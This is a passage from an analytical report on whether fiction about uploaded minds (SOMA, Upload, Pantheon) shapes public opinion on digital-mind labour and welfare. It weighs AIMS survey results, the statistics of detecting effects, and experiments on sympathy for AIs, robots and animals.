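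Her point about the player's viewpoint may also explain why so much of what people write about *SOMA* concerns identity. The player always sees through Simon's eyes, so after each copy it is natural to ask which one you are now. Because the player never sees through Brandon's eyes, asking what it is like to be him takes an effort that the game doesn't require, and the player is also busy avoiding monsters.

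Salisbury describes the repeated questioning as "eerie", like talking to "the broken record of a person's life". She notes that the scanned staff hadn't understood what might happen to them, but she doesn't say that what she did to them was wrong. Shamus Young did think the scene needed a defence.

She did show some concern for copies, however. When Simon is copied into a diving suit, the old Simon is left unconscious in the chair, and she chose to kill him so that he wouldn't wake up abandoned. She also ends by advising readers not to get scanned, because "you never really know what will be done with your data". This is close to the worry about owned uploads, but it is advice for the person being scanned and doesn't address what anyone owes the copy.

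### Why writers are a poor sample of viewers

Most people who watch a series never write about it, and those who do have particular reasons for writing. Critics write to a deadline, often after seeing only the first few episodes. Students who are assigned Benjamin on reproduction and Brown on things tend to write essays about people becoming objects. Fans write because they love the series, while people who gave up after one episode usually watch something else instead of writing about it.

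Even a small difference in how often people write can make a reaction seem more common than it was. Suppose 100,000 people watch a series and it makes 5,000 of them think about forced labour. If 2% of those 5,000 write about it, they produce 100 pieces. If 0.4% of the other 95,000 write anything, they produce 380. Labour would then appear in 21% of the pieces, although only 5% of viewers had thought about it.

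These numbers are invented, and the bias could easily run the other way. Someone who has recently lost a parent may be especially likely to write about Maddie and her father, which would make grief look more common than it is. Counting more reviews would not fix this, because a larger set would have the same bias. A researcher would have to ask a random sample of viewers what they thought the series was about.

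The reviews and essays can show that an interpretation exists. Some viewers of *Pantheon* and *Upload* talked about slavery after watching, without a researcher prompting them.

### Use outside fandom

Marinotti and Lubin's legal article on *Upload* is the clearest case of someone using one of the three works to discuss how digital minds might be treated. It may have reached lawyers who never watched the series.

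That is influence of a sort, but it is hard to say how much the series contributed. Legal scholars often invent hypothetical cases, and Marinotti and Lubin might have made the same argument about an imaginary company. *Upload* supplied a ready-made example and a title. To show that the series changed their minds, a researcher would need to know what they thought about uploads before they saw it.

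It is an open question whether lawmakers, campaigners or staff at AI companies have drawn on any of the three works. Public citations could give only a partial answer, since someone who got an idea for a bill from one of these works would have little reason to say so in the bill. A quotation in a speech would also be weak evidence of influence, because politicians often use familiar stories to illustrate positions they already hold.

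### Other stories about owned minds

Anyone who got the idea from fiction could have found it in many other works, including *Black Mirror*. Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* lists 31 million views in six months for the show's seventh season alone.

*Cyberpunk 2077* (2020), a role-playing game from the Polish studio CD Projekt Red, has sold tens of millions of copies, many times what Frictional has reported for *SOMA*. Its villain, the Arasaka corporation, has a program called Soulkiller that copies people's minds and kills them in the process. Arasaka keeps the copies in a digital prison. The player spends most of the game with one of them, the dead rock star Johnny Silverhand, on a chip in the player character's head. Johnny complains constantly and seems much more like a person than a recording. Arasaka does not put him to work, so the game deals more with the ownership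 of copied minds than with their labour.

*Citizen Sleeper* (2022) is much smaller and fits the labour claim better than any of the three works. The player is a Sleeper, a copy of a human mind running in an artificial body that a company owns. The Sleeper has escaped to a space station, but the body breaks down without a drug that the company controls. Each day the player chooses odd jobs to pay for food and the next dose. The player spends hours budgeting as a fugitive worker, while *Pantheon* shows a captive one from the outside for an episode or two.

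A story can make the same point without uploads. In the Apple TV+ series *Severance*, office workers have had surgery that separates their memories of work from the rest of their lives. The self at the office knows only work and can't resign unless the self who goes home agrees. The office self is in much the same position as Chanda in his loop, but has a living brain. The Cancelled Sci Fi post that reported *Pantheon* had missed Netflix's Top 10 also reported that *Severance* had 557 million minutes of viewing in a single week, more than *Upload* had in the week its second season came out.

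A viewer who worries in 2026 about enslaved digital minds may have met the idea in one or several of these works, and may not remember which came first. Demetrick's classmates compared *Pantheon* with the anime series *Ghost in the Shell* as well as with *Upload*. One of those who had never heard of *Pantheon* recognised its plot from *Upload*, and said that comedy dealt with consent and "digital slavery". The commenter may have thought of that phrase while watching *Upload*, or may have just read it in Demetrick's essay.

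## What opinion surveys show about digital minds and labour

In 2023, about half of American adults with an opinion on the matter supported a ban on using sentient AIs for labour without the AIs' consent, a share that had not measurably changed since 2021. Surveys reach people who would never write a review or an essay, so they are much better evidence of what the public thinks than reviews and essays are. They are weaker evidence of why people hold these views, particularly since the main survey on the subject did not ask about *SOMA*, *Upload* or *Pantheon*.

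### The AIMS survey and its three waves

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run the AIMS survey since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports on the first wave, which covered 1,232 adults in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited people to match the US census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. They registered their predictions in advance and found more moral consideration for AIs than they had expected.

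The second wave covered 1,169 adults in April and May 2023. A one-off supplement, mostly about the risks of AI, surveyed another 1,099 from May to July. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), a paper for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, combines both 2023 surveys with the first wave, 3,500 people in total.

For the third wave, in November and December 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,099 adults from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two groups.

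The survey shows respondents definitions of its main terms. It defines "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, and gives "virtual copies of human brains" as an example. An upload therefore counts as a robot/AI in the survey, though most respondents probably picture a robot or a chatbot.

### The labour ban question

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 47.9% of respondents supported a worldwide ban on making sentient robots or AIs work without their consent, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* The margin of error is about three points, so it is unclear whether a majority supported the ban.

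The percentage also leaves out anyone who chose "No opinion", because it divides the number who agreed at least somewhat by the number who gave an opinion. In 2021, an average of 18% had no opinion on the group of questions that includes the labour ban. If the same share had no opinion on the ban in 2023, about 39% of all adults supported it and 43% opposed it.

Support in 2023 did not differ significantly from support in 2021, but the survey could easily have missed a rise or fall of two or three points. After weighting, the two samples were about as precise as random samples of 942 and 1,109 people, which can reliably detect only changes of at least four or five points.

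A ban on developing sentient AI at all is more popular. Pauketat and colleagues found that support for it was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. They group the question with proposals to ban AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, and treat all three as measures of caution. The increase may also reflect growing concern for digital minds, since a ban would prevent their exploitation, but people who fear sentient machines have just as much reason to support it.

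The difference may also come from the wording. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not think consent applies to AIs. A respondent who thinks programs can't consent might reject the labour ban as confused. Another might accept that an AI can consent, but reject the ban because he thinks an AI built to enjoy its work would always agree. The survey would record both as opposed to the ban.

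Respondents also disagree about whether the question is hypothetical. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed and 38% were not sure, so some of them could think the ban applies to existing products such as phone chatbots.

### Cruelty and labour

People in the 2021 survey were readier to condemn cruelty than to support new rights. Pauketat and colleagues give these figures for people with an opinion:

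| Statement about sentient AIs | Agreed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| They deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them | 81.6% |
| It is right to protect them from vindictive or retaliatory punishment | 75.8% |
| They deserve respect | 74.9% |
| Damaging them physically without their consent is wrong | 67.8% |
| Welfare standards should protect their well-being | 59.0% |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 48.3% |
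| They should have legal rights | 37.2% |

At 47.9%, the labour ban would come near the bottom of this list, although its figure is from 2023.

The pattern suggests that Brandon Wan's distress in *SOMA* would trouble more people than Vinod Chanda's work in *Pantheon*. Almost everyone would condemn Chanda's bosses for having him killed and scanned. But once he is in the loop, they make money from him without taking pleasure in his pain, and on an ordinary day he may not feel any. Most of the popular survey statements don't cover that situation.

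The comparison isn't quite fair, because the popular statements are mostly about what is right or wrong. People can agree that sadism is bad without supporting any new law, whereas a global ban would need laws and inspectors, and some people dislike bans in general. But welfare standards would also need laws and inspectors, and they had about 11 points more support than the labour ban.

The wording may also inflate the figures. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that in a survey entirely about sentient AIs, people may agree with statements out of habit or give the answer that sounds decent. This affects the exact percentages more than comparisons between survey waves, as long as these tendencies stay constant.

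### Servants, and a forecast of exploitation

In the same 2021 survey, 80.1% agreed that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. The researchers wrote the statement themselves, inspired by Joanna Bryson's 2010 essay on robots as slaves.

This seems to contradict the support for a labour ban, but some respondents must have held both views. If 80% want AIs to be subservient and 48% want to ban unconsented labour by sentient ones, at least 28% want both. This estimate assumes that the ban was about as popular in 2021 as in 2023 and ignores people with no opinion.

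The statement about subservience doesn't mention sentience, so a person can consistently want a satnav to follow instructions and object to forcing a mind that can suffer to work. Someone could also want sentient AIs to be both subservient and well treated, as many people want their dogs to be. The 80% figure shows that most people assume by default that machines are there to serve, but not that the public would accept the forced labour of uploads.

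The researchers also asked people to imagine a future in which sentient AIs are common and to rate how far humans would exploit their labour. The average answer was 3.26 in 2021 and 3.23 in 2023, a little above the middle of a five-point scale. In 2021 people thought it slightly more likely that humans would use AIs as research subjects, with an average answer of 3.40.

Of all the AIMS questions, this comes closest to asking whether people see digital minds as possible victims of labour abuse. Respondents seem to see them that way mildly, and no more so in 2023 than in 2021. But the question asks for a forecast, so a person who expected to profit from the exploitation could give the same answer as one who was horrified by it. It also supplies the idea, so someone who had never thought about AIs as exploited workers would still have to pick a number. To find out whether the idea occurs to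 people unprompted, a researcher would have to ask an open question, such as what could go wrong for a digital mind, and count how many respondents mention work.

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) examined which characteristics were associated with this forecast and five others among the 2,401 people in the first two main waves. Political orientation was related to all six forecasts, as were a tendency to treat nonhuman things as human and the belief that present-day AIs have minds. People could have picked up these broad habits of thought from fiction, religion, using a chatbot, or none of these.

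### Copies of brains and characters in games

In another AIMS question, respondents say how much moral concern they think they should show for 11 kinds of robot or AI. One of these, "exact digital copies of human brains", more or less describes an upload.

These copies received the most concern of the 11 types in both years, averaging 3.33 in 2021 and 3.43 in 2023 on a scale from 1 to 5. Video game characters received the least, averaging 2.46 in 2021. The other types include companion robots, factory robots, personal assistants and "complex language algorithms", a category that would now include ChatGPT.

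The high score for brain copies is encouraging for anyone who hopes people would treat uploads well. Most respondents have probably never thought much about uploading, yet on average they put a copied brain ahead of every robot on the list. They may reason that a copy of a person is more like a person than a robot is. A viewer of *Pantheon* might reason the same way, so the score alone is not evidence that fiction has had any influence.

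Brandon Wan belongs at both ends of this list, because he is a digital copy of a human brain in the story but a video game character on the player's computer, whose lines were recorded by an actor. A player who rates game characters 1 and brain copies 5 can be upset by his panic without contradicting herself, because she is responding to what he would be if the story were true.

The question is about concern in general, so the answers can't be used to separate worry about pain from worry about work. Respondents also rate how much concern they think they *should* show, so someone who gives a 4 may still be happy to have a copied brain work for them.

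### Why two reports on the same survey disagree

It is unclear whether concern for AIs rose between 2021 and 2023, because the researchers' publications give different impressions. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 questions and combined scores in their web report on the second wave, also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, and found that only nine had changed significantly. They name only one kind of AI for which concern rose, the animal-like companion robot. The CHI paper, however, reports a significant increase both in moral concern and in how much mind people see in AIs.

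The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence to require. If a researcher tests 93 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, four or five will look significant by chance even if nobody has changed their mind. To deal with this, both publications control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the changes they call significant. The CHI paper allows a rate of 10%. The usual choice is 5%, and if the web report used that, some changes would count as significant in the paper but not in the web report.

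The standard procedure ranks the changes by p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if opinion had stayed the same. Roughly speaking, the change in ninth place out of 93 must then have a p-value below 9/93 of the chosen rate:

| Tolerated share of false alarms | Limit for the ninth change out of 93 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0048 |
| 10% | 0.0097 |

A change ranked ninth with a p-value of 0.007 would fail the first test and pass the second, even though people's answers would be the same.

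The researchers used general linear models, which can give slightly different p-values from a direct comparison of two weighted averages. The choice of method can decide whether a rise as small as the tenth of a point for brain copies is statistically significant. If individual answers typically vary by about 1.4 points around the average, which is plausible on a five-point scale, samples of this size would show a difference that large about one time in nine even if attitudes had not changed.

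Support for the labour ban did not change significantly, even under the paper's more lenient standard. In the web report, Pauketat and colleagues also mention small, non-significant falls in support for welfare standards and in the belief that sentient AIs deserve respect. So people may have become slightly more concerned about particular AIs without becoming more supportive of rules to protect them.

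### Exposure to AI narratives

The best support for the idea that stories matter comes from the 2021 report. People with more exposure to what the researchers call AI narratives scored higher on most measures of moral consideration. Exposure predicted five of the six measures and seven of nine forecasts about the future, even after the researchers controlled for age, politics and other characteristics. Owning a robot or an AI device predicted none of them. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that narratives and information may shape public opinion more than owning the technology does.

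The measure is much broader than its name. It averages the answers to two questions. One asks how often people read or watch material about robots or AI, with examples including stories, films, comics, news, product descriptions and journal papers. The other, which is unrelated to narratives, asks how often they interact with AI or robotic devices that respond to them and choose their own behaviour.

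An engineer who reads AI papers and works with robots every day would therefore get a very high score even if she had never seen a science fiction film, and would outscore someone who had watched all of *Upload* but never uses a chatbot. Such a measure cannot show whether fiction has any connection with concern for AIs, or whether news and direct contact explain the whole relationship.

Even a measure of exposure to fiction alone would not show whether fiction shaped people's attitudes or their attitudes drew them to the fiction. Pauketat and colleagues say their results are correlations and recommend more research on how narratives shape attitudes.

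The later waves give reason to doubt that exposure has a large effect. Exposure rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, but support for the labour ban did not. This may be because most of the additional exposure was news about ChatGPT and the dangers of AI, which would be unlikely to make people sympathise with chatbots.

The second reason is that in 2024 the Prolific sample had more exposure to AI than the Ipsos sample but showed less moral concern. In the Prolific sample, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample, but moral concern averaged 2.51, compared with 2.94. Pauketat and colleagues estimated that the extra exposure should have raised the Prolific score by about 0.04 points. Instead it was 0.43 points lower, and the researchers mostly could not explain why. The Prolific sample was also more liberal, less religious and better educated,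 but these differences did not explain the gap either.

Exposure is associated with concern among otherwise similar people, but the connection is weak enough for other differences to outweigh it. Recruiting people in a different way changed support for a ban on developing sentient AI from 66% to 57%, more than it changed in the three years between the first and third waves.

### Science fiction fans and support for uploading

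The 2023 supplement is more relevant because it has separate questions about science fiction and uploading. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the Sentience Institute reports that self-described science fiction fans were more concerned about how humans treat AIs and more likely to support a bill of rights for sentient ones.

Fans also trusted AIs more and felt more positive emotions towards them, which makes it less likely that they had taken a warning from the fiction. *Pantheon* might persuade a viewer that uploads need legal rights, but it offers no obvious reason to trust chatbots. A simpler explanation is that many science fiction fans like the idea of artificial minds, and people tend to want good treatment for things they like.

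The supplement also found that Americans generally opposed uploading. One question listed arguments on both sides before asking for people's views. The arguments in favour were that uploaded humans might use fewer resources, live longer and be more intelligent. The arguments against were that uploading might mean we are no longer truly human and might distract us from improving the real world. Neither list mentioned a company that owns the server, and a person who opposed uploading because of what happens to Chanda could not have given that reason.

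Brewer and Cuddy's 2024 survey of 1,015 people found that those who watched more science fiction were more likely to support developing mind uploading. This is what one would expect if watching the genre gradually makes people more enthusiastic about the technologies it often depicts. But this survey, too, did not ask how anyone should treat an upload once it exists.

Support for the technology is a poor substitute for that question, because supporters could answer it either way. One viewer of *Upload* might want a place at Lakeview and give no thought to the residents who freeze when their data runs out. Another might want uploading to go ahead, but only if uploads have full legal rights. A third might want nobody to make uploads at all, because she fears they would be enslaved. On Brewer and Cuddy's question, the first two would count as supporters and the third as an opponent, though she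 may care most about uploads.

Their survey gives no sign that science fiction's warnings about companies abusing uploads have put its audience off the technology. Heavy viewers were more keen on developing it, whereas one might expect them to be less keen if the genre had mainly taught them to fear such abuse. Perhaps the pleasant afterlives make a stronger impression than the prisons, or perhaps people who already like the technology watch more of the genre.

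### ChatGPT, LaMDA and the dates of the surveys

To see whether a series changed public opinion, a researcher would want one survey shortly before it came out and another shortly after, with nothing else happening in between. The AIMS dates are far from this ideal:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | *SOMA* |
| May 2020 | *Upload*, season 1 |
| **November–December 2021** | **First AIMS wave** |
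| March 2022 | *Upload*, season 2 |
| June 2022 | A Google engineer says the chatbot LaMDA is sentient |
| September 2022 | *Pantheon*, season 1 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |
| **April–May 2023** | **Second AIMS wave** |
| October 2023 | *Upload*, season 3; *Pantheon*, season 2, in Australia and New Zealand |
| November 2024 | *Pantheon*, season 1, on Netflix |
| **November–December 2024** | **Third AIMS wave** |

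AIMS can't show whether *SOMA* or the first season of *Upload* changed attitudes, because both came out before the survey's first wave. *SOMA* had been out for six years by then, and the first season of *Upload* for a year and a half.

The first season of *Pantheon* came out between two survey waves, but so did two events that reached far more people. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He wrote that it wanted Google to treat it as an employee rather than as property, and to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Anyone who followed the story could have got the idea of unconsented AI labour from the news. ChatGPT was released five months later, and millions of people began giving orders to a machine that answered in fluent English.

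Support for the labour ban showed no detectable jump by 2023, and even if it had, it would have been very hard to credit *Pantheon*. The lack of change doesn't prove that nothing had an effect, because influences can cancel out. Pauketat and colleagues found that people felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023, and suggest that attention to its risks may come at the expense of moral consideration for AIs. If so, ChatGPT could have made some people less willing to protect AIs while LaMDA, or a television series, made others more willing.

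*Pantheon* alone could have had this double effect. Viewers who mainly remember Chanda's desk might want to ban the use of uploads for labour, while those who mainly remember his missile might want to ban uploads altogether.

The period from 2023 to 2024 looks more promising, because it includes the third season of *Upload*, in which rich men try to replace living employees with uploads. But it also includes a year and a half of rapid progress in AI. *Pantheon* arrived on Netflix the month the third wave began, so many American viewers would have discovered it too late to affect their answers.

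In 2021, survey respondents already showed more concern for copies of human brains than for any other kind of AI. LaMDA was not yet in the news, ChatGPT did not exist, and *Pantheon* came out the following year, so none of them can have caused this. Older science fiction is a possible cause, and so is the fact that a copied brain sounds more human than a cleaning robot.

### How big an effect would have to be

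Even a perfectly timed national survey would be unlikely to detect the influence of one series. Suppose that 5% of American adults watched it, a generous estimate given the published audience figures, and that it raised support for the labour ban among them by 10 percentage points. National support would then rise by only half a point, well within a three-point margin of error.

To move the national figure by about 4.5 points, enough to show up between two waves of AIMS, the effect or the audience would have to be enormous:

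| Share of adults who watched | Rise in support among viewers | Rise in the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 90 points | 4.5 points |
| 45% | 10 points | 4.5 points |

The second row is impossible if about half of the viewers already supported the ban, because support among them could rise by only about 50 points. The third row would require nearly half of the country to watch the same series.

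Detecting a rise of half a point would require about 77,000 people in each wave, more than 60 times as many as AIMS has had, and surveys that large would be too expensive. The flat result for the labour ban is therefore equally compatible with the three works having had no effect and with their having had a fairly strong effect on the people who saw them.

A better plan would be to ask people what they have watched and compare viewers with everyone else. If 5% of a sample the size of the 2023 wave had watched the series, that would be only 58 viewers. The margin of error for that group would be about 13 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. A researcher who recruited 400 viewers and 400 similar people who hadn't seen the series could detect a difference of about seven points, but would still have to find out whether the viewers already held that opinion before watching.

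## What experiments show about stories and concern for nonhuman minds

No known experiment has randomly assigned people to play *SOMA* or to watch *Pantheon* or *Upload* and then asked them about digital minds. Random assignment should make those who see the story and those who don't alike on average beforehand, so a difference afterwards would probably come from the story. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* found that being a science fiction fan was among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs, but this is only a correlation.

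Researchers have run experiments of this kind with similar material, including an episode of *Black Mirror*, a film about a service robot and stories about mistreated monkeys. In experiments that measured both sympathy for the particular victim and views about the wider group, sympathy usually increased, while views about the group changed less reliably. The second finding is more relevant to public attitudes to digital minds, since those are views about a group.

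### A digital copy forced to run a house

The experiment in Brandt's *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence* came closest to testing one of the three works. Brandt showed 102 American college students clips from the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas". In the clips, a digital copy of a person's mind learns that it lives inside a smart-home computer. It endures weeks of sensory deprivation until it obeys its owner, then manages the owner's household and daily schedule. The copy's work fits the 1930 definition of forced labour better than Vinod Chanda's loop in *Pantheon* does, because the copy knows what will happen if it refuses.

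One group of students watched only the copy's discovery, which lasts four and a half minutes, a second also watched the training, and a third watched all twelve minutes. Students who saw the whole sequence reported more sympathy and concern for the copy than those who saw only the discovery, but their views on sentient AI in general did not detectably differ. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students as a whole agreed that such an AI deserves not to suffer cruelty (4.50) and leaned against letting people own one (3.10).

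The lack of a difference is weak evidence that the clips had no wider effect. With about 34 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points on the cruelty question. Every student also saw some of the story. A character's discovery that they are a copy inside a kitchen appliance is disturbing enough to change a few minds by itself, but Brandt could not have detected this effect because no group watched something unrelated.

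The increase in sympathy is also open to doubt. Brandt started with 169 students and removed 67 who had not finished the survey. If more students quit during the longest video than during the others, those who finished it may have been unusually patient or sympathetic, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Brandt also did not ask about labour or repeat any questions later.

### What a whole film changed

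In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length science fiction films from 2012, and asked their questions twice. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief befriends his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, follows journalists who go to interview the inventor of a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

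Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of how such machines could help elderly people, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they answered again about 16 days later. But they were not detectably more willing to use a service robot on either occasion.

Appel and colleagues did find an indirect connection. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their principles, and students who felt this way were more willing to use one. The researchers acknowledge their sample may have been too small to reveal an overall effect. They also suggest that understanding a technology better could put some people off.

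*Pantheon* could similarly teach viewers what an upload is without leading them to agree on how to treat one. The lasting difference in the robot experiment makes this fairly plausible, since few people have a clear idea of uploading before they see it in a story.

However, answers to the question about willingness reveal little about moral concern. Someone who would happily let a robot look after her grandmother would be benefiting from a sentient being's labour if the robot turned out to be sentient, but her answer doesn't show whether she thinks the robot is owed anything.

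A preregistered experiment by Black and Barnes, published in 2021 and summarised in Bisk's *Does Being Exposed to Science Fiction Affect Your Moral Imagination and Creativity?* (2025), tested whether watching science fiction makes people better at thinking about moral problems that existing rules don't cover. Among the 221 participants, those who watched science fiction television did no better on moral imagination or creativity than those who watched realistic television.

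Among the science fiction viewers, though, those who were more engaged scored higher on both measures, which was not true of people who watched realistic programmes. This roughly fits the theory of narrative transportation. But the researchers didn't control how engaged viewers were, only which programmes they watched, and imaginative people may find science fiction more engaging. Moral imagination also differs from concern, since a viewer could think creatively about the rights of uploads and still side with Logorhythms.

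### Stories about mistreated animals

Experiments on animal stories test more directly whether concern for one victim extends to the rest of its kind. *The effect of narratives on attitudes toward animal welfare and pro-social behaviour* (Petterson, Currie and colleagues, 2022) reviews several by Małecki and colleagues in Poland. In 2016 Małecki's team found that people who read a passage from a novel about an animal's suffering were more concerned about animal welfare than people who read an unrelated passage from the same book. In 2018 the team reported that the effect was still present after a week, in a sample of 62.

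The team did not find the effect in a separate sample of 410 people tested two months after reading. Because different people took part, it is unclear whether the effect had faded or the small study had exaggerated it. The story also did not make people more willing to donate to an animal charity.

Petterson and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments with British readers. They used a translation of a story that Małecki's team had used, about a capuchin monkey called Clotho whom people exploit and abuse. It runs to about a thousand words and takes five minutes to read. For the first experiment they toned down the violence, and they compared the story with a true story and a factual description, both also about a monkey called Clotho. Later they added other comparisons:

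| What readers of the fiction were compared with | Concern for animal welfare, fiction | Concern for animal welfare, comparison | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true story about a monkey | 5.52 | 5.42 | No |
| A factual description of a monkey | 5.52 | 5.34 | No |
| An article about dark matter | 5.52 | 5.20 | Yes |
| An unrelated true text, with the violence restored to the fiction | 5.46 | 5.45 | No |
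| True stories, with either a monkey or a lizard as the victim in both kinds of text | 5.69 | 5.37 | Yes |

In the first experiment, readers of the fictional story felt much more for Clotho, a monkey, than readers of the factual description did, scoring 5.80 against 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. The two groups hardly differed in their general concern for animals.

The two significant results are inconclusive. Petterson and colleagues recruited the dark matter readers separately, after the first experiment, so participants were not assigned to texts entirely at random. In the last experiment, the fiction raised concern for monkeys, lizards and nature in general, whichever animal it was about. This may be a real effect of fiction, or it may come from other differences between the texts, which different people wrote. Readers of the fiction were no more willing to donate in that experiment, and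 with the violence restored they were less willing than readers of the unrelated text.

One reason to expect more from a story about uploads is that many people are left to persuade, since opinion on the labour ban question is split nearly in half. Petterson's British readers, by contrast, already cared a lot about animals, with averages above 5 out of 7 even after reading about dark matter. Averages in one of the Polish studies were at most about 4.1.

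Anna Sewell's novel *Black Beauty* is a more encouraging case than the laboratory experiments. It is told from the point of view of a working horse, and Petterson and colleagues say it prompted bans on many common abusive practices. It is the nearest precedent for a story that improves the treatment of nonhuman workers. But a novel can help to change the law by giving campaigners something to quote, even if most of its readers go on treating their horses as before. Sewell's readers also saw real horses in the street, whereas *Pantheon* viewers have no real uploads to help.

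### An AI kept late at work

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans in all. Everyone read the same short account of a working day for Corion, an imaginary office assistant. The morning goes well, but in the afternoon the boss blames Corion for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues stop working.

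In one experiment, 256 people first read either that Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came in or that it felt nothing. On a 100-point scale, the average rating of Corion's sentience was about 6 among those who read that it felt nothing and 69 among those who read that it felt pleasure.

Their views on AIs in general changed much less. Agreement with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" was about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant in two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people. The rise was about 0.2 standard deviations in the smallest experiment, 0.4 in the middle one and 0.3 in the largest.

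Support for banning advanced forms of AI showed no consistent pattern. It was higher among people who read about a sentient Corion in the first of these experiments, lower in the next, and no different in the largest. None of the bans concerned labour, but the result suggests that concern for AIs and support for laws about them do not always change together.

The Corion experiments support the conclusion that people become slightly more considerate towards AIs when they read about one that can feel. They don't show whether reading about an overworked AI creates sympathy, because every participant read about the overtime, so it can't explain any difference between the groups. To find out whether the mistreatment mattered, a researcher would have to compare a sentient Corion who stays late with a sentient Corion who goes home on time. *Pantheon* and *Upload* both present their uploads as feeling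 beings, so they might have some effect of this kind even on a viewer who never thinks about work.

The experiments also varied whether Corion could set its own goals and act independently. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful in every test, whereas describing it as sentient did so in only one of three experiments. If viewers respond as Corion's readers did, Chanda's escape would make them more wary of digital minds. It might not make them less sympathetic, because autonomy also slightly increased moral consideration.

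### Paying people to hurt a chatbot

*Reluctance to Harm AI* (Allen, Lewis and Caviola, 2025) describes an economic game that is the closest experimental parallel to questioning Brandon Wan. In each of three rounds, a player could earn a small bonus by "harming" a chatbot or give up the money and leave it alone. The researchers set up the chatbot to describe its pain vividly and plead for the harm to stop. If the player spared it, it expressed gratitude and relief.

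The 394 players harmed the chatbot in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds. In a later version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 American players did so in an average of 1.4 rounds. People therefore took the money about half the time, which could show either reluctance or a willingness to be cruel for a fairly small sum. Few believed the chatbot could suffer, so hardly any of them can have thought they were hurting someone. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) reports that players in the earlier version rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, where 100 means as much as a human.

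Many of those who held back from harming the AI told the researchers that doing so was "just wrong", or that it reflected bad character or a tendency to harm others. These reasons can apply even if the chatbot feels nothing. Similarly, a *SOMA* player who feels guilty about Brandon may be ashamed of what she was prepared to do without being especially worried about digital minds.

In the later version, people became less willing to harm the chatbot as the game went on. Its pleading may have affected them. Or some may have pressed the harmful button at first to see what would happen, as a *SOMA* player might send Brandon to the ski lodge, and then had no reason to press it again.

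The game tests cruelty, and nobody in it forces the chatbot to work. It also measures how people treat an AI, whereas the claim about fiction is about what they believe afterwards. To study guilt in *SOMA*, a researcher could randomly assign some people to question Brandon and others to watch recordings of those sessions. If pressing the button matters, the players should feel guiltier than the watchers. The researcher would then have to ask both groups about uploads in general, since guilt about Brandon might not extend to other uploads.

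An authority figure may weaken such feelings. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) describes experiments by Bartneck and colleagues, modelled on Stanley Milgram's, in which people were less inhibited about harming a robot on instruction than about harming a human. A *SOMA* player may likewise feel less guilty because Catherine wants the questioning to continue.

### From monkeys and chatbots to uploads

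In an experiment described in *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, people gave more moral consideration to artificial entities the more human-like they seemed in mind, body and behaviour. Uploads have an advantage over chatbots here because they are copies of people, with minds about as human-like as an artificial entity's could be.

Many people still doubt that uploads would feel anything. Caviola describes a study in which people imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a friendly colleague called Emma, who turns out to be an AI. They read that experts all agreed her feelings were real, but most still rated her less sentient than an ant. In another version, Emma was a digital replica of a human brain, and her average rating rose only to match the ant's.

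This doesn't necessarily contradict the AIMS survey, where copies of human brains received more moral concern than any other kind of AI. A brain copy can rank first among machines and still rank far below a chimpanzee. The AIMS question also asked how much concern people *should* show, and someone unsure whether Emma feels anything might think it wise to treat her well just in case.

A series may be better than a paragraph at overcoming such doubts. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five experiments with 3,455 people, in which several details raised people's ratings, including an emotional connection with the AI. The largest increase came when the AI had gradually turned from a human into a machine while keeping its memories. *Pantheon* and *Upload* both use something like this. Viewers meet Chanda and Nathan Brown as living men, and the uploads remember being them. The resemblance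 is only partial, because a laser scanner destroys the brain, which is far from a gradual transition. In *SOMA*, the player never meets Brandon alive.

Screen stories also show uploads with faces. Küster and colleagues showed 160 people videos of robots and concluded that surprisingly human-like abilities may do more than appearance to make a robot seem to have a mind, while appearance may attract more compassion. Chanda has both, because the animators draw him as a tired man at a desk. Alliance's technicians could get the same work from him without seeing a face. Viewers' sympathy for Chanda might therefore not extend to a real upload if its owner shows it only as a progress bar.

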